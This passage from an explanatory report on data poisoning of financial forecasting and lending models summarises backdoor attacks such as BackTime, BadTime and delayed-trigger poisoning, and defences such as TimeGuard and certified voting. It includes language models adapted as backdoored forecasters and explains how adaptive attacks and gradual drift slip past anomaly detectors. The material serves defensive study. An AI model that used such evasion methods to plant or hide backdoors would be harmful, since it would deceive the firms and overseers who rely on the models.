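Suppose a model forecasts 100 independent series. To measure how unusual a day is, a checker divides each series' deviation from its average by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the data is clean and normally distributed, this total has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. Someone who shifts one series by three of its standard deviations raises the expected total by 3² = 9, which is 9 / 14.1 = 0.6 of the total's standard deviation. If the checker looked at that series alone, the squared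 deviation would have a standard deviation of 1.4 on clean data, so the same increase would be more than six standard deviations.

Measuring whole windows dilutes the change further. A 24-day window of 100 series has 2,400 values, so the total rises by only 0.13 of its standard deviation. Heavy tails also make the total noisier. If returns follow the *t*-distribution with five degrees of freedom used earlier, the one-day rise falls from 0.6 to 0.3 standard deviations.

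Testing each of the 100 series separately keeps noise in the others from hiding a change in one, but each test then needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. With normal noise and a 5% chance of any false alarm that day, the combined test detects a shift of three standard deviations in one series about 16% of the time, and the separate tests detect it about 32% of the time. An attacker can also spread the change across many series. Shifting 30 of them by half a standard deviation each raises the combined test's sum of squared z-scores by only 7.5 on average, and no single series looks odd.

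### No wrong class and no fixed normal

A wrong class label can stand out because it sharply raises the training loss. If a model gives a safe borrower a 2% chance of default, the usual logarithmic loss for that loan is 0.02 when it is labeled "repaid" and 3.9 when it is labeled "default". In return forecasting, a small change to the target has a much smaller effect. For a stock with 1% daily volatility, adding 0.1 percentage points to the true return raises the expected squared error by only 1%. Returns also have no classes, so a checker can't look for odd records among those that share a label, as spectral signatures and activation clustering do.

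Drift makes it hard to say what normal data looks like. For the same stock, the difference in average annual return between two successive five-year periods has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, even if nothing about the company or the market has changed. A manipulation that gradually added five points a year to the second period would be well within this normal variation. Real changes, such as a new level of interest rates, make these differences larger, so an analyst could easily mistake the manipulation for a new market regime.

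### The first backdoors in multivariate forecasts

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, describe what they believe is the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several time series together. They used three road traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one electricity transformer dataset, but no financial data.

The attack starts at 3% of the time steps, choosing those where a clean model forecasts badly, because a preliminary experiment showed that models learn backdoors more easily there. At each of these steps, it writes a four-step trigger into 30% of the series and replaces the next seven steps with a shape that the attacker wants the model to forecast. In market data, the chosen steps would probably include crashes and surprise announcements, when a checker expects strange values anyway.

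The 3% figure understates the amount of editing. The attack changes 11 steps for each starting point, so if the altered stretches don't overlap, they cover a third of the training period and about a tenth of all the values. In the main traffic dataset, that could be 550,000 altered values. The attack is still subtle because each change is limited in size and resembles nearby data.

On that dataset, the poisoned models' forecasts after a trigger missed the attacker's shape by 17.5 on average. Their ordinary forecasts missed the real traffic by 18.2, so they followed the planted shape about as closely as they forecast real traffic. Models trained on clean data missed the real traffic by 17.3, and a firm could easily attribute the difference to drift. Crude attacks also worked to some extent. With random triggers, the forecasts missed the attacker's shape by 22.0, compared with 35.6 for clean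 models.

Lin and colleagues then tried to find the altered stretches with two neural anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered step gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the five datasets, GDN scored between 0.53 and 0.65 and USAD between 0.50 and 0.54. If the anomaly scores are roughly normally distributed, even a detector with an AUC of 0.65 catches only about 14% of altered steps at a 5% false alarm rate. As in the benchmarks described earlier, the detectors also had the advantage of training on clean data.

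These results have little bearing on checks that compare the data with a trusted copy, since that comparison would reveal every edit. The backdoor would also be hard to use. To place a trigger in 30% of the series for a model of 500 stocks, an attacker would have to alter 150 live prices at once, four times in a row, which would probably require access to the price feed.

### Thirteen defences

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the most thorough study of defences. It adapts thirteen existing defences to forecasting and introduces a new one, TimeGuard. The table shows some of the results on the main traffic dataset, averaged over three forecasting models. A good defence increases the distance between the forecast and the attacker's shape without increasing the ordinary error.

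| Defence | Needs clean data | Distance from attacker's shape, random trigger | Distance from attacker's shape, BackTime | Ordinary error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17.8 | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Spectral signatures | No | 18.4 | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| ABL, which uses training loss | No | 19.1 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 30.9 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| PDB, which plants a second backdoor | Yes | 54.7 | 22.4 | 19.0 |
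| TimeGuard | No | 104.7 | 39.3 | 18.0 |

Filters that delete whole windows, such as spectral signatures, barely helped. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because a window with 70% clean channels looks mostly clean. The best evidence comes from their own method, TimeGuard. When it accepted or rejected whole windows instead of individual channels, its distance under BackTime fell from 39.3 to 14.9, almost the same as with no defence.

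Dilution may not be the only reason. Spectral signatures need classes, so the researchers created them by grouping windows with similar activations, which may have worked badly. Running the filters on data with every channel poisoned would be a useful test, because there would be no clean channels to dilute the signal. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind but report results only for PDB and TimeGuard.

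Defences based on training loss assume that a model learns poisoned examples unusually quickly. In one of the forecasting experiments, poisoned and clean windows had similar losses after the first few passes through the data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because a model that predicts continuous values can soon fit both kinds of window fairly well, and because many overlapping windows contain only part of the trigger or the planted shape. With BackTime's settings, each planted stretch touches 34 windows, but only one has the whole trigger in its input and the whole shape in its answer. Some of the other 33 may be hard to fit, so neither a low nor a high loss reliably identifies the poisoned windows.

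Fine-tuning the finished model on data known to be clean, in this case 5% of the training windows, weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. PDB did better by planting a harmless backdoor that the defender activates in every input to override the attacker's. However, the researchers gave PDB the length of the attacker's trigger, which they admit is unrealistic.

Clean market data also goes out of date. A fund that trusts only data from before a suspected attack would have to fine-tune its model on old market conditions, and the model might forget genuine patterns that have appeared since.

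Three other defences examine inputs while the model is in use. The best had an average AUC of 0.55 on the two attacks in the main comparison. The slowest took 278 seconds to process 200 traffic forecasts that normally took 2.5 seconds. It would be too slow for fast trading, but not for a model that makes one forecast a day.

### Choosing training data channel by channel

TimeGuard selects training data separately for each channel in each window. If 30 of 100 stocks have false values in a window, the model can still learn from the other 70. TimeGuard starts with two filters, each keeping 20% of a channel's windows.

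One filter trains a second model to reconstruct the past 12 steps from the next 12, and keeps the windows with the smallest errors. The attack teaches the forecasting model to predict the attacker's shape from the trigger. The trigger can't necessarily be predicted from the shape, so the second model should reconstruct it badly.

The other filter measures how strongly each window correlates with its 20 or 32 most similar windows and keeps the windows with the weakest correlations. It targets repetition because an attacker who reuses a trigger and a shape creates windows that resemble one another. The correlation gives most weight to the steps around the boundary between past and future, where BackTime makes its changes.

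The model trains for 10 passes on the windows that pass both filters, about 4% of each channel if the filters are independent. Over the next 90 passes, the trusted share grows from 20% to 50%. At each stage, TimeGuard takes up to 1.5 times as many of the least repetitive windows as it needs and keeps those with the lowest loss. Choosing by loss alone worked much worse, with a distance of 22.9 under BackTime instead of 39.3.

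Nguyen and colleagues support the repetition filter with a theorem. It treats the model as one that averages past answers, with more weight on inputs similar to the current one. After a trigger, the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target is then at most

*N*<sub>c</sub>*M*ε / (*N*<sub>p</sub> e<sup>−γσ²</sup>) + *L*σ.

Here *N*<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned windows, *N*<sub>c</sub> is the number of other windows, and σ measures how far the poisoned inputs are from the triggered one. *M* is the most that the other answers can differ from the attacker's target, and ε is the greatest similarity between the triggered input and any other input. γ describes how quickly similarity falls with distance, and *L* describes how quickly the target changes with the input. Both terms shrink as σ gets smaller, so backdoors work well when the poisoned windows are alike.

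Nguyen and colleagues conclude that successful backdoors tend to create clusters of similar windows. But an upper limit shows only that similarity is enough for a strong backdoor, not that it is necessary. They tested whether it is necessary with an adaptive attacker who knows about both filters, makes the poisoned windows less alike and makes the planted link work better in reverse. Without a defence, this attack was only slightly weaker than BackTime, with a distance of 15.3 instead of 14.2, and the ordinary error rose slightly, from 17.6 to 18.8. TimeGuard still helped against the adaptive attack, but it increased the distance to only 30.6, compared with 39.3 under the original attack.

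On the same traffic data, forecasts from Lin and colleagues' clean models were 35.6 away from the attacker's shape. TimeGuard's distance of 39.3 is close to that, which suggests that it removed most of BackTime's effect, but the comparison is rough because only two of the three forecasting models were the same in both studies. TimeGuard's distance of 104.7 with random triggers is harder to interpret. A forecast that is far from the attacker's shape can also be far from the truth, so a trading model that reacts wildly to a trigger could still lose money.

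TimeGuard also performed less well on the electricity data. Under BackTime, TimeGuard and PDB reached almost the same distance (1.44 and 1.42), and TimeGuard raised the ordinary error by 14%. With one of the three forecasting models, simple fine-tuning beat TimeGuard on both measures, although fine-tuning had the advantage of clean data.

On the main traffic dataset, TimeGuard increased the average training time from 36 to 56 minutes. On a larger dataset with 2,352 channels, roughly the number of stocks a large fund might follow, training time rose from under two hours to more than six, and the ordinary error rose by 9%. These increases are modest for a model that a fund retrains monthly.

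A bigger concern for a fund is that TimeGuard may discard useful data, because it treats repetition as suspicious and a return model makes money by finding patterns that repeat. The repetition filter is also more likely to keep unusual windows, so it might keep an isolated false value that an ordinary anomaly test would flag. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining such defences with provenance checks.

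### Exchange rates and pretrained models

Nguyen and colleagues also tested TimeGuard on one set of market data, daily exchange rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. They planted BackTime's backdoor in the same three forecasting models.

| Model | Distance from attacker's shape, no defence | Distance, TimeGuard | Ordinary error, no defence | Ordinary error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
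| FEDformer | 0.021 | 0.112 | 0.0097 | 0.0080 |
| SimpleTM | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.0070 | 0.0067 |
| TimesNet | 0.109 | 0.141 | 0.0309 | 0.0383 |

TimeGuard worked well for the first two models and made their ordinary forecasts slightly more accurate. The backdoor seems to have barely worked in TimesNet, because its forecasts were already far from the shape the attacker wanted. TimeGuard raised the error of TimesNet's ordinary forecasts by 24%.

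This evidence is encouraging but limited for finance. The data consists of exchange rate levels, and today's rate is usually a good forecast of tomorrow's. Returns are much noisier, as the earlier calculations showed. The attack was also large. At BackTime's usual settings, it could alter the rates of two or three currencies on up to a third of the training days, which anyone would notice if they compared the file with a second source of exchange rates.

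The researchers also tested drift by multiplying all the traffic values in the test data by 1.2. The ordinary error of the undefended models rose from 18.4 to 23.6, a much larger increase than the backdoor had caused in Lin and colleagues' experiments. TimeGuard's error was similar (23.3), and it still kept forecasts from following the attacker's shape. But the change affected only the test data, so the experiment didn't test how well the filters select training windows from a period of changing traffic, the equivalent of a changing market.

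Pretraining did not protect models from poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues used AutoTimes to turn three language models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B) into traffic forecasters, and trained them on data poisoned with BackTime. The models' forecasts differed from the attacker's target shape by only 6.0 to 6.2, a smaller distance than for five of the six conventional models tested. TimeGuard increased this distance to between 32 and 34, but lengthened training for the largest model from 14 hours to about 19.

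All three models had been pretrained on text rather than time series, and only the traffic data was poisoned. The experiment therefore doesn't cover a fund that downloads a general forecasting model whose pretraining data was poisoned. TimeGuard could check only the data the fund used to adapt the model, and the fund would have no snapshot of the original training data.

### Delayed effects and outsourced training

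In BackTime, the planted shape follows immediately after the trigger and appears at the same time in every affected series. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its attack can start a seven-step shape at any of six positions in a 12-step forecast, and the position can differ between series. For example, a trigger in today's prices might make a model forecast a rise in one stock tomorrow and in another next week.

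A checker who looks for a strange stretch followed directly by a repeated shape could miss a delayed attack, where the shape starts some steps after the trigger. TimeGuard's repetition filter may have a similar weakness, because it gives little weight to steps far from the boundary between past and future. If the shape starts five steps late, its first step gets only 4% of the weight it would get at the boundary. But the trigger is still next to the boundary, so the filter might find the repetition there instead. Nguyen and colleagues mention the delayed attack but don't include it in their main comparison.

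Liu and colleagues tested whether USAD could find the altered steps in three traffic datasets. Its AUC was 0.49 to 0.53 for the delayed attack and 0.53 to 0.57 for BackTime. The delay therefore made little difference to USAD's performance, which was already close to chance against BackTime.

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with a different kind of access, a malicious employee at an outside company to which a firm sends its data for training. The employee poisons the data, changes the training procedure and returns a model with a backdoor. The firm's own copy remains clean, so a snapshot comparison or an anomaly test on it would find nothing. TimeGuard wouldn't help either, because whoever uses it has to control the training. Nguyen and colleagues report good results against BadTime's trigger, but only for models they trained themselves.

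BadTime also works on much longer forecasts. When the model forecast 720 steps ahead, the backdoor reduced the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target shape by 47% compared with a clean model. The trigger can appear in different series from the ones whose forecasts it changes. In the main experiments, it occupied 14 steps in each of two series and changed the forecast of one. Someone who checks only the history of the stock with the strange forecast could therefore miss the cause.

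Xiang and colleagues tested GDN and USAD on six datasets, including the same exchange rates. As a control, they also shifted values by three standard deviations where the trigger would go. The table shows the exchange rate results, averaged over six forecasting models for the two attacks.

| Change to the exchange rates | USAD, AUC | USAD, share caught at 5% false alarms | GDN, AUC | GDN, share caught at 5% false alarms |
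|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 0.46 | 0% | 0.59 | 0% |
| BadTime | 0.49 | 6% | 0.51 | 6% |
| Three-standard-deviation shift | 0.84 | 57% | 0.94 | 4% |

Neither detector found the backdoors. GDN's result on the control shows why AUC alone can mislead. Its AUC was high, at 0.94, but at a 5% false alarm rate it caught only 4% of the shifted windows, about as many as random flagging would. A firm choosing a detector should ask how much it catches at a false alarm rate its staff can handle.

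The detectors did somewhat better against BackTime on three of the electricity datasets, where their average AUC was between 0.60 and 0.80. These figures are higher than those Lin and colleagues reported for their electricity data, so BackTime's changes are not always as well hidden as they were in the original tests. The detectors still caught at most 13% of the changes on these three datasets at a 5% false alarm rate.

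Fine-tuning removed BadTime's backdoor only when the defender had a lot of clean data. Xiang and colleagues measured removal on a scale where 100% means the model's forecasts are as far from the attacker's shape as a clean model's. With 5% of the training data, fine-tuning achieved 52% on one electricity dataset, 18% on another and 20% on weather data. With half of the data, it achieved between 86% and 95%. A firm that fine-tunes on half its data repeats much of the training it paid someone else to do.

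The model's error on ordinary inputs stayed close to a clean model's whether or not fine-tuning had removed the backdoor, so a firm can't use accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

### Stock forecasts without altered training data

Published attacks on stock forecasts are easier to find for changes to a model's inputs than for changes to its training data. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, trained a neural network on up to ten years of daily prices for 360 stocks in the S&P 500. The network used the last 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. A simulated attacker with full access to the trained model doubled the slope of the forecast by making small changes to the input prices. A second neural network, used to distinguish real price histories from altered ones, was right only 57% of the time.

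In NIST's terms, this is evasion. The training data was clean, so the results don't show how much poisoning a stock model can withstand or whether a check would find it. Like the altered headlines described earlier, the false prices would matter for training only if a fund archived them and retrained on the archive. Comparing the archive with the exchange's records would reveal the changes, but examining the prices alone might not, given the 57% accuracy.

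The earlier *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (2016), by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, is another study of evasion as defined here, despite its title. Its attacker feeds false past values to a forecasting model that is already fixed, to pull the forecasts towards a chosen target.

### Small changes across many retrainings

A fund that retrains every month on the latest five years of data replaces only a sixtieth of the data each time. Suppose someone alters 3% of the values in each new month. Altered values make up 0.05% of the training data after one month, 0.6% after a year and 3% after five years. If the fund compares each new model only with the previous one, every change looks small. Comparing the new model with one from two years ago would reveal a larger difference, but some of that difference would come from real changes in the market.

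The two earlier experiments on gradual poisoning, by Zhan and colleagues and by Paladini and colleagues, did not use forecasting models, so they don't show how quickly damage would grow in one. But Zhan and colleagues found that errors jumped suddenly after ten rounds that had looked harmless, so a few such rounds are weak evidence that later ones will be harmless.

Retraining the detector as well can hide the manipulation completely. Suppose a vendor sells a monthly estimate of visits to a retailer's shops, and a check flags any estimate more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous twelve. Someone at the vendor inflates the estimate by 0.2 standard deviations in the first month, 0.4 in the second, and so on.

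After the first year, the average of the previous twelve months is always 6.5 months behind the current month, so the gap stays at 6.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 standard deviations however long the manipulation continues. The steady rise also increases the measured standard deviation by about a fifth, which reduces the typical score to 1.1. After two years, the estimate is 4.8 standard deviations too high, yet only an unusually large random variation would set off the alarm.

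A check that keeps the average and standard deviation from before the manipulation would typically raise an alarm after about 15 months. It would do the same if the retailer really were gaining visitors by opening new shops. Running both versions of the check reveals that the series has moved slowly away from its old level. To find out why, the fund needs evidence the vendor doesn't control, such as the retailer's reported sales or the number of shops it has opened.

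## Testing the checks and limiting the harm from what they miss

Running the checks described so far may not tell a firm how many manipulations they would find in its own data. The firm can measure this with a planted-change test, in which someone secretly alters a copy of the data and the firm counts how many of the changes its checks find. Published results are a poor substitute because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, not under real financial operating conditions.

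### Planting changes in a copy

The test has five steps:

1. List the changes that a real insider, supplier or customer could make, such as a constant drift, a false adjustment factor, or flipped labels in one group. For each pattern, choose several sizes, from one that should be undetectable to one that nobody could miss.
2. Have someone who doesn't run the checks make each change in a separate copy of the data and keep a sealed record. This person also leaves some copies unaltered.
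3. Run every check on every copy, without telling the staff which copies are altered.
4. Retrain the model on each copy and count the decisions that differ from those of a model trained on the original data.
5. Plot the share of changes found against their size, and then against the number of decisions they changed.

Staff should handle alarms during the test as they normally would, because a check doesn't help if an analyst dismisses a correct alarm. The unaltered copies are needed to measure the false alarm rate, since without them a check that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

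The firm should first retrain the model several times on the original data to measure how often the resulting models' decisions differ. If they differ for 0.3% of applicants, a planted change that alters 0.3% of decisions has had no measurable effect.

Each size of planted change should be tested many times. If a check finds 16 out of 20 planted changes, its true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The planted values should also have the same format as real ones. If real prices have two decimals and planted prices have six, a check may find the planted ones only because of the extra decimals.

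The earlier lending example shows why the firm needs both plots. A lender has 100,000 past loans and rejects any group with a predicted default rate above 10%. In one group of 1,000 borrowers, 200 defaulted, and one collections office handled 600 of the group's loans, including 120 of the defaults. Among all other borrowers, 2% defaulted. The lender tests two checks. One flags a loan if at least nine of its ten nearest neighbours have the opposite label. The other retrains the model, leaving out one office's loans at a time, and raises an alarm if decisions change. The table gives calculated results.

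| Planted change | Labels changed | Found by neighbour check | Alarm when leaving out one office | Applicants whose decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 120 | 96% | No | None |
| Random flips | 1,000 | 95% | No | None |
| Office hides defaults in the group | 60 | 0% | No | None |
| Office hides defaults in the group | 90 | 0% | No | None |
| Office hides defaults in the group | 120 | 0% | Yes | 1% |

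If the lender tested only random flips, it would conclude that the neighbour check is excellent and that leaving out offices is useless. In the second plot, however, the neighbour check finds only harmless changes, while leaving out offices catches the one that matters. The neighbour check also flags about 2,000 genuine defaults each time, so its precision is low even for random flips.

### Why random changes don't represent an adaptive attacker

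An adaptive attacker knows the detection method and chooses changes that pass it. Suppose an insider could make 1,000 harmful changes, and a check would find 950 of them. Testing the check on randomly chosen changes would give a detection rate of about 95%. But an insider who can run the check beforehand will pick one of the other 50, and the check will miss it.

This happened in the earlier experiments by Koh and colleagues, where only attacks designed with the filters in mind got past all five.

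A second round should therefore use a colleague who knows the checks and can try draft changes against them, but has only the access a real attacker would have. The firm should report the two rounds separately. If the colleague gets changes past the checks, the firm has found a weakness it can fix, but a failure shows only that one person could not do so in the time allowed.

### Limiting the effect of extreme values

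Some training methods limit the harm from changes that no check finds. The simplest use a robust loss, which is a measure of prediction error that gives less weight to large errors. A common one is the Huber loss. For an error *e* and a chosen threshold *c*, it is

*e*²/2, if |*e*| is at most *c*,

*c*|*e*| − *c*²/2, if |*e*| is larger.

When a record's error exceeds the threshold *c*, the loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so no record can influence the model more than one whose error is *c*.

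Suppose a model estimates a stock's average daily return from 250 days of data with 1% daily volatility, and someone changes one return to 10%. With squared error, the estimate rises by about 0.04 percentage points, which is more than a share index typically gains in a day. With the Huber loss and a threshold of 1.5%, it rises by about 0.007 percentage points.

A robust loss gives no protection against many small changes. If someone adds 0.1 percentage points to all 250 returns, both estimates rise by 0.1 points. A robust loss can also increase the harm when false records outnumber genuine ones of the same kind. After the office hides 120 defaults, the lender's model gives the group an 8% chance of default. Each false "repaid" label has a logarithmic loss of 0.08, while each of the 80 defaults still recorded correctly has a loss of 2.5. A method that gives less weight to records with high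 losses would therefore discount the correctly recorded defaults.

Similarly, for forecasting models, Nguyen and colleagues found that selecting training windows by low loss alone let in more poisoned windows than TimeGuard did.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit how many models a false record can affect. They divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and have the models vote on each decision. Adding or removing one record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote.

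This gives a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that a particular decision would stay the same under any attack up to a stated size. If the winning answer has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *n*<sub>2</sub>, the decision can't change as long as the number of affected models is at most

(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, the limit is 20 models, or 19 if the runner-up would win a tie. Twenty changed votes make it 50 to 50, and one more reverses the decision.

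The number of altered records that the vote can tolerate depends on how the firm divides the data. Levine and Feizi assign each record to a part by its contents. Altering a record then counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the false version may appear in another, so the guarantee covers only 10 altered records. If the firm instead divides the data by a field that the attacker can't change, such as the customer number, each altered record affects one model and the guarantee covers 20.

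A lender could also put all the records from one office in the same part. An office that falsifies 1,000 loans would then change at most one vote. In the example, the 120 hidden defaults would affect about 70 of 100 models if the lender divided the loans at random, but only one if it divided them by office. But if one office handles nearly all borrowers of a certain type, the other models would vote on such borrowers after being trained on almost none of them.

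The guarantee fails if the models share anything calculated from the whole dataset. For example, if a bank scales every payment by the average of all payments, one false amount slightly changes the data for every model. Levine and Feizi found this problem in an image program they had adapted, and they fixed it by scaling each part of the dataset separately.

The certificate also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it assumes the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. It applies to one decision at a time, so an attacker using the same false records against thousands of decisions may not be able to change them all. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates the minimum share of a group of decisions guaranteed to stay correct under one shared attack.

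### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so accuracy usually falls as the number of models rises. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, the set of 50,000 small training photographs used in earlier experiments. The last two columns cover a version of the method that protects only against changed labels. It first learns general features from all the images without their labels, then trains each voting model on the labels in its own part of the data.

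| Models | Accuracy, any change | Additions or removals tolerated | Accuracy, label changes only | Label changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

The "tolerated" columns give the largest attack under which at least half of the test images are certain to be classified correctly. With 1,000 models and no restriction on the attacker, fewer than half of the images are classified correctly even without an attack.

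The label-only version suits a bank worried about dishonest investigators, who can change labels but not payments. Its accuracy might fall more in fraud detection than it did on CIFAR-10, because frauds are rare, while CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class. If 2% of a million payments are fraudulent and the bank splits the payments among 1,000 models, each model trains on only about 20 frauds.

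Later methods have improved the trade-off only slightly. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) let the parts overlap in a controlled way, which raised the share of certified images by up to 4.77 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

Voting may lose little accuracy when the signal is very simple. Suppose the full dataset shows that a feature raises returns, with an effect 3.5 standard errors above zero. In a hundredth of the data, the effect is on average only 0.35 standard errors above zero, so a model trained on that portion gets the direction right 64% of the time. But the majority vote of 100 such models is right 99.8% of the time. Reversing the typical vote of 64 to 36 would take more than 14 altered models.

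### Voting on time series

Overlapping windows break the guarantee for forecasting models. In the earlier example, each window covers 24 days, so one false return appears in up to 24 windows. If a fund assigns windows to 100 models at random, those 24 windows reach about 21 models on average and 24 at worst. A vote of 70 to 30 is guaranteed against up to 20 altered models, so the certificate doesn't cover even one false return.

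The fund can restore the guarantee by giving each model its own block of time and discarding every window that crosses from one block to the next. It could divide ten years of daily data into 20 blocks of 126 days, each with 103 complete windows per stock, and would lose about 17% of its windows. A false closing price at a boundary could still change a return in each of two blocks, so the fund should also leave out the first return of every block.

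With 20 models, a vote of 14 to 6 tolerates four altered blocks, however many values the attacker changes within them. The vote doesn't protect against a drift that runs through all ten years. Dividing the data into 100 blocks would be impractical, because each would be 25 days long and contain only two windows per stock. Features that look back further than 24 days need wider gaps, and a 250-day moving average wouldn't fit inside one of the 126-day blocks.

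Voting requires a choice, such as "up" or "down". For a numerical forecast, the fund can use the median of the 20 models' forecasts. If an attacker alters four of the models, the median still lies between the sixth and fifteenth smallest of the original forecasts.

Weak signals are a bigger problem than overlap for return forecasts. Models that predict a stock's direction correctly 51% of the time will often split almost evenly, and a vote of 11 to 9 tolerates at most one altered block.

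Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, tested voting among models from different periods by having them sort about 192,000 news headlines into 41 categories. They trained only one new model each month, on that month's headlines, and let the latest 24 models vote. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the guarantee covered attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months, however many headlines the attacker added or removed.

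The guarantee is much weaker if the training periods overlap. When a fund retrains every month on the latest twelve months, one month of false data reaches twelve models. Shorter periods avoid this, but they can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how quickly the world changes. In Wang and Feizi's data, a model trained on one month of headlines recognised 59% of world news, compared with 26% for one trained on twelve months. For college news, the twelve-month model did better, recognising 57% compared with 42%.

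Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't backdate their data. This is reasonable for fraudsters, who can add payments only as they make them, but not for an engineer who can edit old prices. The fund can partly solve this problem by storing each monthly model when it finishes training, because later edits to the price history can't change what a stored model has learned.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

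As of December 2026, there appears to be no published certificate for forecasting models trained on poisoned data. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), which studies how slight changes to the inputs mislead large forecasting models, lists certified robustness as future work.

The newest general method may be useful for slight changes. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train many models that vote on each answer. Each model learns from a random sample of the data, with random noise added to the features, so an alteration much smaller than the noise can have little effect on the vote. In a backdoor test on handwritten 1s and 7s, they guaranteed correct answers for over 45% of images with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee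 once more than 0.5% was poisoned. But the advantage over sampling alone shrinks quickly as the changes grow, and on the full set of handwritten digits it almost disappeared when the largest allowed change to each image doubled. They also had to train 10,000 models for the digits, and they tested only images.

Nobody seems to have applied this idea to returns, but the standard formula for normally distributed noise suggests what it could achieve. If the models vote 70 to 30, the decision is safe as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes is less than 0.52 times the noise's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1%, equal to the stock's own volatility, a fund could tolerate one basis point added to each of about 2,750 returns, which is more than ten years of daily data for one stock. Overlap between windows wouldn't matter, because the fund would add the noise before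 cutting the data into windows. But noise this large doubles the variance of the returns, so a model would need about twice as much data to learn the same signal. A return model would also seldom produce a vote as clear as 70 to 30.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the possible data changes, every training step and the final test in a single optimization problem. The solution shows exactly whether an attack of a given size could succeed, but only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training records. These problems become hard to solve as they grow, so the method will probably suit small models best.

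### Responding to an alarm

When a check finds something suspicious, the firm has to protect its evidence before it repairs anything:

1. Stop scheduled retraining, which could overwrite evidence and spread the change to a new model. Preserve the data, models and access logs. The current model can usually keep running under tighter limits, because switching off a fraud model entirely may do more harm than a few poisoned records.
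2. Compare the suspect data with the stored snapshots to find the first delivery or internal edit that contains the change. This date shows which models learned from it.
3. Find out whether the cause is a vendor error, a market event or manipulation.
4. Retrain without the suspect data. If one source or person is under suspicion, leave out everything they could have altered, not only the values that a check flagged.
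5. Compare the new model's decisions with the live model's, particularly for the customers or stocks where someone could have gained.
6. If the differences matter, replace the live model. Use the retrained model if it has passed validation, or else roll back to the last model trained before the date found in step 2.

The table shows the comparisons that usually separate the causes of a strange price.

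| Comparison | Vendor error | Market event | Manipulation inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's original delivery | Matches the firm's data | Matches | Differs |
| The exchange and other vendors | Differ | Match | Differ |
| The firm's access logs | No edit | No edit | An edit, unless someone altered the log |

These comparisons can't distinguish manipulation by someone at the vendor from a vendor error, or trades made to mislead a model from other market events. To retrain the model, the firm needs to know only whether the data is correct, but the motive affects how it should investigate. If manipulation is possible, the firm should limit who knows about the investigation, since the person responsible may work on the team.

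Wang and Feizi's certificate can help after an alarm, because it also applies to data that is already poisoned. Suppose 20 of 24 monthly fraud models vote to block a payment and four vote to pass it. If an attack began within the last seven months, it could have affected at most seven models. Even if it changed all seven votes from pass to block, the vote without the attack would have been 13 to 11 for blocking. The bank can therefore concentrate on payments with closer votes.

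Rolling back has drawbacks too. If the manipulation began 18 months ago, the last clean fraud model was not trained on the types of fraud that have appeared since. Replacing the model also doesn't undo past decisions, so a lender still has to review the loans that the poisoned model approved. A bank should check the labels of payments that the poisoned model passed before adding them to the next training set.

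### Limiting losses before anyone notices

Position limits reduce losses even when every check fails. If a fund can't invest more than 1% of its money in one stock, a backdoor that makes it buy a stock just before a 30% fall costs it at most 0.3% of its total value. The limit also makes the attack less attractive, because smaller orders move prices less and leave less profit for an outsider who buys first.

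A lender can set a similar limit on loans to borrowers whom a new model approves but the old one rejected. Suppose it allows only 100 such loans of $10,000 each until it has seen how many borrowers repay. If 20% default instead of the predicted 8%, and the lender recovers nothing, the unexpected loss is $120,000, compared with $1.2 million on 1,000 loans.

Limits on single positions don't prevent small losses spread over hundreds of stocks. A limit on the fund's total loss does, but it will also sometimes stop a clean model during an ordinary bad period.

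A fund can also keep a reference model trained only on data up to a fixed date, and halve its position in a stock whenever the reference model and the newer model disagree about the stock's direction. This reduces the harm from anything an attacker changed after that date. It also reduces the profit from real changes in the market, which only the newer model has learned about. The fund should investigate when disagreements are unusually frequent or involve only a few stocks.

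### What supervisors require

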